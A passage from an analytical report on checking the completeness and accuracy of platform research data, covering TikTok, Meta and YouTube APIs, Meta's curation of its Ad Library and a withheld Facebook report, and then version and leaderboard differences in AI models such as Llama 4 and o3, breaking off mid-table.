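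If the public pages had not been checked, deleted videos would also have been counted as API failures. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) gives an idea of how often videos disappear. Its researchers tried to scrape 4.9 million videos from 347 donated histories and found 83.4% of them. The rest had been deleted or belonged to accounts that had been made private.

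Entrena-Serrano and colleagues ran a second test in which deletion could explain few of the missing videos. For a week in May 2025, they collected the first 100 videos that TikTok showed each day to a German visitor who had not logged in. They then gathered those creators' other videos and picked ten at random from each of 339 creators. TikTok warns that new videos take up to 48 hours to reach the API, and the team found high failure rates for up to 72 hours, so it used only videos at least three days old. It also left out Canadian creators. The API returned all ten videos for 69.3% of the creators and none for five (1.5%), including the British newspaper *The Sun*.

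The team sent TikTok examples and an advance copy of the report. TikTok agreed to schedule a meeting, but had not published an explanation when the report came out. The team also set up a public dashboard that checks ten of the missing videos every day, and most of them stayed unavailable over the first month.

Donated links can prove that the API lacks particular public videos. They are less reliable for estimating what share of TikTok's videos it lacks, because the donors are volunteers and the links cover only what they happened to watch. Donors who watch a lot of Canadian comedy would produce an estimate higher than one in eight.

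### Test accounts

Researchers can also create the viewing history themselves. For *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) ran two test accounts, each posing as an adult man in Switzerland. One scrolled through Instagram's Explore feed from July to November 2024, during the US presidential campaign. The other used TikTok's For You feed in January and February 2025, before the German federal election. A language model scored each post for political content, and the account liked the relevant ones, which influenced what the platform showed it next. The accounts gathered over 4,000 posts in more than 200 hours. Both feeds recommend only public posts, so all of them were public when they appeared.

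The software saved everything the platform sent to the browser at the moment of viewing, so the researchers had a full copy of each post rather than a donated link to a video that may have disappeared years ago. Between March and June 2025, they looked for the same posts in the TikTok Research API and in the Meta Content Library, Meta's equivalent for Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

Matching the posts users see to those in the research interface was easy for TikTok, which uses the same video ID on its website and in its API. Meta's Content Library replaces the IDs of posts and creators with new ones and offers no lookup by web address. Bekavac and Mayer had to upload a list of creators' account addresses to find out which creators the library covered, and then search for each post by its caption. They checked by hand 79 posts that had no caption and 35 whose captions also appeared on other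 posts. A failed match could therefore mean that the search went wrong rather than that the post was missing, though the manual checks make many such errors unlikely.

About three quarters of the TikTok posts and half of the Instagram posts were available through the research interfaces. Most of the missing TikTok posts may have been deleted or made private. When the researchers rechecked the posts on TikTok itself, 82.3% were still online on 17 February 2025 and 76.7% on 4 March, before most of the API queries. The API would then account for only a few percentage points of the loss. These disappearances still bias research, because the posts that moderators remove are often the ones that a study of harmful content needs. Many were also widely viewed, with between a third and two fifths of the vanished posts having already passed 100,000 plays.

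The Instagram loss has a different likely cause. For much of the study period Meta gave full data access only for accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Bekavac and Mayer applied this cut-off and two later ones to the posts that their account had seen:

| Minimum followers | Meta introduced it in | Posts below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | (earlier rule) | 49.35% |
| 1,000 | November 2024 | 11.45% |
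| 100 | November 2025 | 2.47% |

The old rule alone would remove half the feed, so it could explain the result without any hidden filtering. As with the 100-share rule in Facebook's URLs dataset, a declared threshold probably caused most of the missing data. Meta has since relaxed the rule, so the figure of about 50% doesn't reflect the library's current eligibility rules, but it still fairly describes what many researchers could get during the 2024 election. The figure may also include some deleted posts, because the first queries came four months after the last Instagram post.

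Researchers could retrieve no Instagram stories or live broadcasts, because these temporary formats usually end before the research tools have processed them. New Instagram accounts can take up to four days to enter the library, so an account that Meta removes within that time may never appear there.

Bekavac and Mayer also compared the metadata. For a single Instagram post, Meta sent the browser 236 fields. The library's API supplied 100 of them, and its point-and-click version only 14. For TikTok, they cite a July 2023 comparison in which the Research API had 32 fields, the website 186 and the Android app 845, so the API lacked about 83% of what the website received. These gaps probably overstate the harm to research, since many fields must be technical details that no social scientist would use. But some of the missing Instagram fields look important. Their names suggest that they record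 moderation decisions, warnings about AI-generated content and limits on resharing, though this is a guess because Meta doesn't document them.

Request limits can make a complete collection impossible, even though they don't hide any particular post. Meta lets researchers run 1,000 queries and download 500,000 comments in any seven days. At that rate, downloading the roughly 3.2 million comments on the most commented post in the sample would take more than six weeks, and some comments would have changed or disappeared by then.

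The study used only one account per platform, both political, so its percentages could differ a lot for accounts about sport or cooking. The platforms' contracts also restrict the methods it needed. Both companies prohibit scraping outside their official tools and limit how researchers may combine the supplied data with outside data, but any comparison of this kind requires combining them.

### Counts on the public page

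Records supplied to researchers can contain wrong numbers. Philipp Darius and his colleagues found this while collecting posts from about 400 political parties for the June 2024 European Parliament elections. Some of the TikTok figures looked odd, so the group scraped the same videos' public pages and compared the numbers (Darius 2024, *Researcher Data Access Under the DSA*).

The like counts from TikTok's API nearly matched those shown to users, but the API greatly understated views and shares. Its comment count was the number of comments plus the number of times users had saved the video, and its follower lists stopped after about 3,000 accounts. Darius suspected that the API was reading from an outdated or incorrect database. TikTok staff promised a fix and said in a call that they had already corrected the like counts after researchers complained. By July 2024, a new sample showed only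 marginal differences.

In *Beyond the margin of error*, Pearson, Silver and colleagues (2025) confirmed the fault in a planned audit. Two teams separately compared TikTok's API with its website, one using tobacco videos and the other election videos. Each team had its own access account, so one team's code or permissions are unlikely to have caused the problem. In data from before July 2024, views, likes, shares and comments all differed significantly between the API and the website in both sets of videos. The API's view counts were often too low by several orders of magnitude. The teams also found public videos that the API did not return and errors when they filtered by username.

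Delay is the main innocent explanation for a wrong count, and TikTok says that view counts from its video search can be up to ten days old. If a two-year-old video has a million views and gains 500 a day, a ten-day-old count would be 995,000, only half a percent too low. If the API returns 3,000 instead, the delay that TikTok describes cannot be the reason. For a video posted last week, delay alone could easily cause such a gap, so a fair comparison uses older videos or collects both numbers on the same day and allows for the stated lag.

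These faults looked like accidents. They affected tobacco videos as well as political ones, TikTok repaired the main ones after complaints, and adding saves to comments is the sort of mistake people make when building a database. But the numbers had been wrong for months, so Darius advised researchers to collect their March to July 2024 data again and called on TikTok to tell its API users about the fault. Researchers who had finished collecting in May without ever checking a public page would have had no reason to suspect an error.

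A later comparison is harder to interpret. *Harnessing Big Data, Hindered by Bias* (Bai and Gu, 2026) compared the API with manual collection and commercial analytics services, using 6,373 videos that 14 American and British creators had posted between 2020 and 2022. The API gave lower view counts but higher comment and share counts than manual collection. Counting saves as comments would explain the higher comment counts but not the higher share counts, since Darius had found shares too low. The API also returned more videos than the other methods, so the data it was checked against were incomplete. Transcripts covered only about 10% of the content and were more common for American men. A researcher who used them to study how people speak on TikTok would have a biased sample even if every transcript were accurate.

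TikTok's API has also failed with visible errors. *Issues with the TikTok Research API and its effect on researchers* (Coelho, Barthelemess and Geissler, 2024) reports that every hashtag query the researchers tried for dates between March 2021 and July 2022 ended in a server error. The failed requests still used up their daily quota. The gap covered the US Supreme Court's decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, which they were studying. TikTok had not answered their bug reports after more than three weeks. Such a failure can be worse for a single project than a wrong view count, because it leaves nothing to analyse, but the researchers at least knew that the data were missing.

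### Repeated and parallel queries

Researchers can run some checks without viewing the public site. They can send the same query to two of a platform's interfaces, or to one interface on different days, and compare the results.

Twitter was the first platform to receive much scrutiny of this kind. A 2013 study by Fred Morstatter and colleagues, which Rieder, Padilla and Coromina (2025) call foundational in *Forgetful by Design*, compared Twitter's free stream, which supplied 1% of public tweets, with the "Firehose", which supplied all of them. The two differed in their mix of topics, in where the tweets came from and in the networks of users they showed, especially during busy events. In *Tampering with Twitter's Sample API* (2018), Jürgen Pfeffer, Katja Mayer and Morstatter partly explained how another Twitter sample was drawn. Twitter selected tweets by the millisecond in which they reached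 its servers, so someone who timed their tweets well could place far more of them in the supposedly random sample. A fuller copy from the same company is about the best reference for checking a sample, although the comparison can't reveal errors that both share.

*Public versus Less-Public News Engagement on Facebook* (2023) found that two Facebook interfaces gave inconsistent counts because they defined links differently. It compared CrowdTangle's count of interactions on public posts containing a link with the other interface's count of all interactions with that link. The public count should never be larger, but for some links it was. The CrowdTangle team explained that its tool included any post containing the link, while the other interface included only posts that attached the link with a preview. After the researchers allowed for this, only 455 links still had a public count larger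 than the total.

A more serious problem with CrowdTangle emerged in 2021, when researchers at New York University and the Université Grenoble Alpes noticed that it lacked posts from the days around the 6 January attack on the US Capitol. Scott (2021), in *Thousands of posts around January 6 riots go missing from Facebook transparency tool*, reported that the posts had been unavailable since at least May and ranged from harmless personal updates to possible incitement. Laura Edelson of the New York team said that tens of thousands of posts were missing, according to Audacy's *Facebook said it accidentally removed thousands of January 6 riot posts*.

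Raw Story's *Thousands of Jan. 6 posts disappear from Facebook's transparency tool* reports that Facebook blamed a data limit in its tools and said it had fixed the error. Facebook also said the posts it had accidentally removed from CrowdTangle had always been available on Facebook itself. A spokesperson added that about 80% of the posts the researchers had flagged did not belong in CrowdTangle because users had deleted them or made them private.

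That claim is plausible, at least in scale. Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) later studied over two million posts by 2,551 US news sources from before and during the riot. They identified 10,811 removed posts, according to Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Too little, too late* (2023), a summary by the New York team. Removals alone can therefore leave a collection of that size about ten thousand posts short. But even if Facebook was right about the 80%, its tool should have included the other fifth of the tens of thousands of missing posts, which is several thousand. Edelson's concern was whether Facebook had known about the gap and kept quiet, which can't be determined from the missing posts.

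The most thorough repeated-query audits concern YouTube, whose search API returns details of up to 500 videos matching a phrase. Researchers get around this limit by searching one day of uploads at a time, which should find every match unless more than 500 were uploaded in a day.

Rieder and colleagues ran eleven such queries every week for six months from April 2024, on subjects from the war in Ukraine to "mukbang" (videos of people eating large meals). For these two popular queries, a search found about 450 videos for each of the most recent 20 days, about 130 for each of the 40 days before those, and 20 or fewer for each earlier day. The 20-day and 60-day cutoffs moved forward with the date of the search. In November, most of the videos from the April search no longer appeared, though most or all of them were still on YouTube.

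The effect on a real topic was large. The team searched five times for videos about the European Parliament election, each time covering the same month of uploads. They counted a video as relevant if its title, description or tags contained words such as "European" and "election".

| Date of search | All videos found | Relevant videos found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2024 | 8,354 | 2,105 |
| 15 July 2024 | 3,035 | 1,246 |
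| 19 August 2024 | 635 | 500 |
| 23 September 2024 | 621 | 491 |
| 28 October 2024 | 610 | 485 |

Someone who waited until late August to search would miss about three quarters of the relevant videos. Only five of the ten most viewed videos in the first search appeared from the third search onwards, although a manual check found all ten still online. The loss depends on the query and its settings. When the team sorted results by date instead of YouTube's default "relevance", searches for Angela Merkel and two other politicians with fewer videos showed little or no decline.

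Efstratiou (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Return That*, looked at older events, such as the Brexit referendum and the 2014 World Cup. He ran identical queries 16 times over 12 weeks, searching separately for each hour of a 28-day period around each event. The number of videos barely changed, but the videos themselves did. To measure this he used the Jaccard similarity of two sets $A$ and $B$, which is the number of items they share divided by the number of items in either:

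$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The Jaccard index, $J$, is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. By the end of the 12 weeks it had fallen to about 0.3 for some topics. If both sets are the same size, the share of each set that also appears in the other is $2J/(1+J)$, or about 46% here. More than half the videos for those topics had changed while the total stayed almost the same, so a researcher who kept only the totals would have missed the change.

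His totals also average between 18 and 27 videos a day for each topic, close to the low level that Rieder and colleagues found in their earlier audit for videos older than 60 days. Searching by the hour had not produced many more videos than searching by the day.

Deletions could not explain why Efstratiou's searches returned different videos, because later searches found old videos that the first had missed. The page limit could not explain it either, since a page can hold 50 results and no hour produced more than 31 videos. He concluded that YouTube samples videos by an undocumented rule that depends on the topic and the date of the request. A video that appeared in one search was likely to appear in the next, as if it stayed in a pool for a while and then rotated out. The topic with the fewest videos, the Higgs boson, had by far the most stable results.

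Repeated searches can also give a rough idea of how much remains unseen. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. If two random searches return $n_1$ and $n_2$ videos with $m$ in common, the size of the whole pool is about

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Rieder and colleagues searched YouTube for mukbang videos uploaded in a single week and got 2,407 results. The same search seven days later returned 775 of these and 1,510 others, for a total of 2,285. Multiplying the two totals and dividing by the overlap (2,407 × 2,285 / 775) gives an estimated pool of about 7,100 videos, about three times what either search found. If YouTube's results tend to persist from one search to the next, as Efstratiou found, the overlap is larger than chance would produce and the true pool is probably bigger.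 Relevance searches also return some unrelated videos, so the estimate covers whatever YouTube treats as a match.

There is no sign that YouTube set out to mislead researchers. Its engineers have written about favouring fresh videos, which makes sense for people looking for something to watch, and the API gives programs access to that same search. But YouTube doesn't mention the decline in its documentation, and it advertises its research programme as giving access to metadata "across the entire public YouTube corpus". Researchers can retrieve a video's details if they already have its ID, and Efstratiou found those lookups reliable, but they can't find all the IDs through search.

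YouTube's website seems to return inconsistent search results, as its API does, so comparing the API with what users see would not have been enough to check for missing videos. *Watching Popular Musicians Learn by Ear* (2024) reports that dozens of videos of people learning songs disappeared from the results between searches made minutes apart, both on the site and through the API. The researchers merged five searches into one list of 255 videos, which they described as a sample. Rieder and colleagues also found more videos by running one search ten times in a row, which raised the count for a single day from 456 to 773.

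## Selective curation and changes made during a study

Researchers can find missing records and wrong counts by comparing an archive with the platform behind it. But the two may agree because the company has cleaned up the platform where it expects outsiders to look, and the comparison would not reveal this. A company can also publish only its better figures or change its system halfway through an experiment. The overall picture can then be misleading even if every record is genuine.

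### Cleaning the Ad Library

Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers*, published on 31 December 2025, draws on internal Meta documents about scam ads. A flood of these ads had upset Japanese regulators in 2024, and Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify the identity of every advertiser. Its staff estimated that this would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking unverified advertisers could cost up to 4.8% of revenue. They also realised that the regulators were testing Meta by searching its Ad Library, a public website where anyone can search Facebook and Instagram ads by keyword.

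Meta's staff then did three things:

1. They identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users of the library most often searched for to find scam ads.
2. They ran the same searches themselves, over and over.
3. They deleted the ads that looked fraudulent, both from the library and from Meta's platforms.

Within a few months, staff wrote in a memo that they had found fewer than 100 such ads in the last week and none in the last four days. A prominent Japanese legislator told a local outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing. Japan did not impose the rules that Meta had feared, though the report does not establish that the cleaner search results were the reason. Meta had also launched a broader enforcement drive in Japan, so some of the improvement was probably real.

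The company then added the method to what staff called a "general global playbook" for dealing with regulators, which it has used in the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand. Staff built keyword lists for each country to imitate what regulators might search for. They also changed the library to show only active ads by default, so scams that Meta has already blocked no longer appear in searches. When an ad turns up in a search, Meta's systems now check it again for violations. Managers had considered removing keyword search altogether but dropped the idea because they feared the regulators' reaction.

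Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, told Reuters that this was not misleading because the company was removing the ads from both its platforms and the library. He argued that fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platform, and said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% over the past year. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater". He argued that the library no longer gave an accurate account of Meta's ads, and that Meta was instead giving itself a good grade.

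Stone has a point about the deletions, because a deleted scam ad can't cheat anyone. But staff described their aim as making such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists", which is a different aim from reducing fraud. That description is the best evidence in the case that Meta meant to influence what observers concluded.

### Why real removals can bias the sample

Suppose a platform carries 1,000,000 ads, of which 50,000 are scams. A regulator has a list of search terms that finds 2,000 of the scams. The platform's staff learn the terms, run the same searches and delete all 2,000. The regulator now finds no scams and concludes that the problem has gone away, although 48,000 are still running, only 4% fewer than before.

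In general, let $q$ be the share of scams that the regulator's terms can find. Staff remove a fraction $r_Q$ of those and a fraction $r_O$ of all the others. The real reduction is

$$R = q\,r_Q + (1-q)\,r_O$$

but the regulator observes $r_Q$, and so overstates the reduction by

$$r_Q - R = (1-q)(r_Q - r_O)$$

This has the same form as the coverage error for incomplete datasets. In the example, it is 0.96 × (100% − 0%), or 96 percentage points. The error disappears if staff remove scams at the same rate everywhere, so ordinary moderation does not distort this kind of measurement. A regulator's searches were never a random sample, but a fall in scams in the search results was decent evidence of a fall on the platform as long as Meta treated those ads like any others. It became much weaker evidence once staff used the regulators' own search terms to find scams to remove.

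Nobody outside Meta knows $q$. Stone's argument is nearly right if a few celebrity names accounted for most of the scams in Japan, because cleaning up those searches would then have removed most of the problem, but it is badly wrong if scammers used thousands of different phrases. His figure for user reports is more useful here than the search results, because people report the ads they see in their feeds, regardless of what regulators search for. However, that figure covers the whole world, comes from Meta, and would also fall if people gave up reporting.

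Increases elsewhere can also mostly offset a real improvement in one country. After Taiwan made Meta verify advertisers, Meta's staff found that its systems showed the blocked ads more often to people in other countries. A Taiwanese regulator would have correctly measured a decline, but could not have inferred from it how much fraudulent advertising Meta was showing worldwide.

### The report that Facebook held back

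Selection can also happen after the figures are ready, when a company decides whether to publish them. On 18 August 2021 Facebook released the *Widely Viewed Content Report* that Giglietto later compared with the URLs dataset. It covered April to June, and the most viewed posts were mostly harmless things like recipes and cute animals. Two days later, the New York Times article *Facebook fearing public outcry shelved earlier report on popular posts* revealed that the company had prepared a similar report for January to March but withheld it. The newspaper had a copy and internal emails in which executives worried that the report would make Facebook look bad.

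The most viewed link of that first quarter was a news article about a Florida doctor who had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. It received nearly 54 million views, according to Gizmodo. The Verge reported that the *South Florida Sun Sentinel* had published it and the *Chicago Tribune* had republished it, under a headline saying that US health authorities were investigating the death. So it is debatable whether the article was misinformation, but it was plainly embarrassing for a company criticized for spreading doubts about vaccines.

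Facebook acknowledged the next day that it had held the report back, as Michigan Public (2021) reported. Stone explained that there were "key fixes to the system we wanted to make". In remarks quoted by Verdict, he also said that Facebook was "guilty of cleaning up our house a bit before we invited company" and that criticism of this was not unfair. He posted a link to the report the same day. The link later expired, but Hendrix (2021) republished the file in *Document*, on the news site Tech Policy Press.

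The "fixes" may have been corrections to how Facebook counted views, which would have been a good reason to delay. They may instead have been changes to what people saw, made before anyone outside looked, in which case the second-quarter report made the platform look better than it had been before the changes. Stone's remark about cleaning the house fits the second reading better, and the emails show that executives were thinking about appearances, but Facebook could easily have had both motives.

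In either case, someone who read only the published report could not have noticed the selection. Facebook had presented it as the first of its kind, so readers saw no gap in a series. If a company looks at each quarter's results before deciding whether to release them, it could withhold every embarrassing quarter, even if that is half of them, and the reports it did publish could all be accurate.

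### An experiment on a feed that was changing

A different problem arose in the biggest collaboration between academics and a platform, in which Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to let outside researchers run experiments on its users during the 2020 US election campaign. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested the algorithm that chooses and orders the posts in a user's feed. The study randomly assigned consenting users either to a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, or to a control group that kept the usual algorithm.

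Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Over three months, their political knowledge and the polarization of their views did not change significantly compared with the control group.

The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Around the election on 3 November, Facebook introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, some of which pushed posts from untrustworthy sources further down the feed. The control group was therefore not getting the usual algorithm for much of the study. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed this out in a 2024 letter to *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* The original paper, also published in *Science*, did not describe the measures.

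Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect of the temporary measures using Facebook's URLs dataset, which had once left out half of US users. They counted views of links to more than a thousand news outlets and used published accuracy ratings to decide which outlets were untrustworthy. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argued that the temporary measures could explain a considerable part of that difference.

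A rough estimate of the effect starts by setting the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content at 100, which makes the algorithmic feed's share 59.1, a gap of 41%. If the measures had lowered the algorithmic share by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm's share would have been 59.1 / 0.76, or about 78, and the gap 22%. But the measures overlapped with only 51 of the 91 days. Allowing for that, the ordinary algorithm's share would have been about 68 and the gap 32%. On either assumption, the ordinary algorithm would still have shown people less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed did.

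The calculation assumes the 24% figure is accurate, which it may not be. Bagchi and colleagues rated whole outlets and only had data on links with at least 100 shares, while the experiment classified posts by whether users had repeatedly broken the rules on misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues also compared two periods without a control group, so other changes in the news after the election could have contributed to the drop. They noted that a surge of false claims about the election would have had the opposite effect, hiding part of the drop.

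The original authors replied that their results had always been a comparison with the algorithm in use at the time, and that they had warned in the paper that a different ranking system might give different results. They stood by their overall conclusions but agreed that readers should not apply the findings to other periods, as Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports. Meta said it had been forthcoming about the measures. The editors of *Science* wrote an editorial, Thorp and Vinson's *Context matters in social media* (2024), because they wanted a more prominent caveat than a letter would provide, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

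The reply is correct that random assignment makes the comparison between the two groups fair, whatever algorithm the control group had. But the control group had an emergency algorithm, and most readers wanted to know about the normal one. The finding on exposure to untrustworthy content is therefore weaker than it looked in 2023.

The Meta study's finding that attitudes did not change has held up better. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment with 4,965 users, run in 2023 without X's cooperation. As in the Meta study, people who switched from the algorithm to a chronological feed showed no significant change in political attitudes. But people who switched in the other direction became somewhat more conservative on policy and current events, by about 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. One likely reason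 for the difference is that the algorithm led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following after it was turned off. So the Meta study's result may be right but provide little evidence about how the algorithm had already affected people before the experiment began. X is a different platform under a different owner, which limits the comparison.

There is no evidence that Facebook introduced the measures to influence the study. It had an obvious reason to act during a disputed election, and the *Wall Street Journal* had reported on the plans in October 2020. Bagchi and colleagues said only that a company that knows it is being studied could conceivably change its algorithm to look better.

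### Independence by permission

Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, served as the collaboration's observer. He spent more than 500 hours in its meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but he did not consider the project a model for others, because the academics had "independence by permission from Meta". Meta had claimed in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had full operational and intellectual independence.

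Wagner explained his reasons in an interview published as Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over research design and interpretation. But Meta paid for the study and held the raw data. Outside researchers could check code and watch by screen share while Meta's staff ran an analysis, but could not load the data onto their own computers. Meta could also refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds.

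Wagner was most uncertain about what Meta's researchers had left unsaid. Former employees told him that their colleagues would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything. One team had asked for data on who follows whom and was refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data, since another team in the project had some. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding. He saw no such reticence about methods, and Columbia Journalism Review reported that Meta had provided virtually all the data the researchers requested.

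The order of publication raised a similar doubt. Meta's researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and had told Wagner they expected those experiments to show the smallest effects. The first headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarization. But experiments are quicker to analyse than studies that combine several kinds of data, and the academics agreed to the order.

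The break-glass measures fit this pattern. Wagner told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the research team had not discussed them widely. The paper could omit them without anyone lying, because including them depended on the academics asking what had changed in the feed and when, and on Meta's staff answering fully.

### How outsiders found out

| Case | Source of the discovery | What it could establish |
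|---|---|---|
| Ad Library cleaning | Leaked internal documents | The method and its purpose, but not how many scams remained |
| Withheld report | Leaked emails and a leaked copy | The contents, and what executives were worried about |
| Feed changes during the experiment | A separate dataset | The approximate size and timing of the effect, but no motive |

Researchers could not have discovered the first two cases from their data. Someone inside Meta had to pass on documents, which a study cannot plan for. The third needed only data, but that data also came from Meta, and Bagchi and colleagues note that the company has not updated the dataset since 2022. The same check would not be possible for a later experiment.

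### Checks that do not depend on a leak

**Undisclosed search terms.** A researcher can write a long list of plausible search terms, use half of them openly every month and keep the other half secret. If scams fall by 90% in the open searches but only 10% in the secret ones, the open searches no longer represent the platform. The company may have targeted the open terms, or scammers may have learned to avoid them. Each secret term can be used only once, because the platform can log it and, in Meta's case, the search triggers another check of the ads it finds. Each round of secret searches therefore needs a new random batch from the list. The same precaution applies to testing AI models, because their providers might recognise a test.

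A company can't predict which ads a random sample of the whole archive will include, so it would have to clean up all of them in advance, which is what the regulator wanted. In the example above, a random sample of 2,000 ads would contain about 96 scams. The researcher would estimate that between 3.9% and 5.7% of all ads were scams, while the regulator's searches found none. This sample would be too small to detect the real drop from 5% to 4.8%, but it would show that scams had not disappeared.

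Drawing a random sample of ads requires a numbered list of all ads, which the company has to finalize before the researcher draws the random numbers. The list should include deleted ads, with the dates they ran and how many people saw them. Otherwise the sample could not include a scam that reached a million people before its removal. A government can also build its own reference for comparison, as Taiwan did with an AI system that scans ads on Meta's platform.

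**A dated log of changes.** Guess and colleagues could have analysed the weeks before and after the break-glass measures separately if they had had the measures' dates. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) reports that Facebook gave a dated list to the congressional committee investigating the attack on the Capitol, but the committee did not publish it. A leaked committee memo that Jackson helped write describes 12 of the 63 measures. Under one, Facebook demoted posts with keywords about voter fraud until 30 November and again after 6 January. Under another, it demoted probable hate speech and incitement until early December and later resumed doing so. The control group's feed therefore changed more than once during the experiment, and comparing the periods before and after a single date would not capture all the changes.

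The log should cover definitions as well as algorithms. The guide to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* already does this for one product by giving separate rules for counting link views in different editions. A publication calendar fixed in advance would make a missing edition of a report easy to notice.

Researchers who can't get a log can record the feed themselves. Gauthier and colleagues paid participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. 784 people ran it at the start of the experiment and 599 at the end. By comparing the two recordings, a researcher could notice that the algorithm had changed between them, but couldn't tell on which day. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an extension that reorders the posts in the browser. For a week it moved hostile political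 posts up or down for some participants and left the feed alone for the others. The researchers controlled the change they were testing, but the platform still supplied the posts and could have altered its own ranking at any time that week.

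## Models that differ in version, configuration or serving

AI developers also change their systems while outsiders are studying them, usually for ordinary business reasons. A developer can train a model further, rewrite its instructions or move it to different computers while keeping the same product name. A researcher may then test something other than the model they meant to study, even if no safeguard affected their requests.

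### From request to answer

When a researcher sends a question to a provider's API, the provider's software first looks up which snapshot the requested model name refers to. Some names always refer to the same snapshot, but the provider updates others to refer to the newest one, so the same code can reach different weights in March and June.

The software then assembles the text the model will read, which may include a system prompt, the earlier conversation and descriptions of tools such as web search. This text can differ between a provider's products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the models' responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse in some ways. Anthropic addressed this largely by changing its chat app's system prompt. Someone who tests the same weights through the API supplies their own system prompt,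 so they might still find the problem.

Next, a load balancer, which spreads traffic over many machines, sends the request to a group of servers. The servers may use different hardware. Anthropic runs its Claude models on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google (Anthropic, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025), and each kind needs its own software.

When the server generates an answer, small numerical differences matter more in long answers because each token depends on the ones before it. If lower precision changes one choice in a thousand, a 500-token answer stays the same with probability $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%, so about four in ten answers will differ somewhere. Most of those changes are harmless rewording, but companies that host the same open model give measurably different answers.

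If the task takes many steps, a program called a harness runs the model repeatedly, carries out its tool calls and controls what the model can still read at the next step. Either the provider or the researcher may write this program.

### The Llama 4 version on the leaderboard

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), praised Maverick's performance relative to its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, is a website where people write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The version Meta offered for download that day was not the one that had earned this score.

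After users raised questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a model customised for human preference. LMArena also said it was adding the released version to its site. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with many emoticons.

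Meta responded that it experiments with many versions and had optimised this one for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised entries and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. But it also notes that nothing told readers the results did not belong to the freely available model. The presentation was misleading because, although Meta disclosed that a separate version existed, it used that version's score to promote a model that people could not expect to perform the same way. Meta obviously customised the entry deliberately, but it is less certain whether it meant readers to confuse the two versions.

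Private testing can inflate a model's score even when the tested and released versions are the same. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that LMArena let a few companies test many variants at once and publish only the best result. They found 27 unreleased Meta variants on LMArena in a single month before the Llama 4 launch. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. A model with a 20-point lead is expected to win 53% of votes rather than 50%, which is a small advantage but could change the order of closely ranked models.

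Many of Singh's co-authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. Their point about selection holds regardless, because it follows from the arithmetic.

Under the policy LMArena published in September 2025, companies may still test several variants privately. But the leaderboard lists only publicly available models, and it marks scores from pre-release votes as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. The new votes come after the company has chosen its variant, so the effect of luck on the score should shrink as they accumulate. Companies may still choose a system prompt for the test, so a listed model may behave differently from the one a researcher reaches through the API.

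### The o3 preview and the released o3

OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested it before release on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) announced the results that December, and the non-profit presented them at an OpenAI event with the company's chief executive, Sam Altman.

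OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it on the same set of 100 puzzles.

| Version | Setting | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | 6 attempts per puzzle | 75.7% |
| Preview, December 2024 | 1,024 attempts per puzzle | 87.5% |
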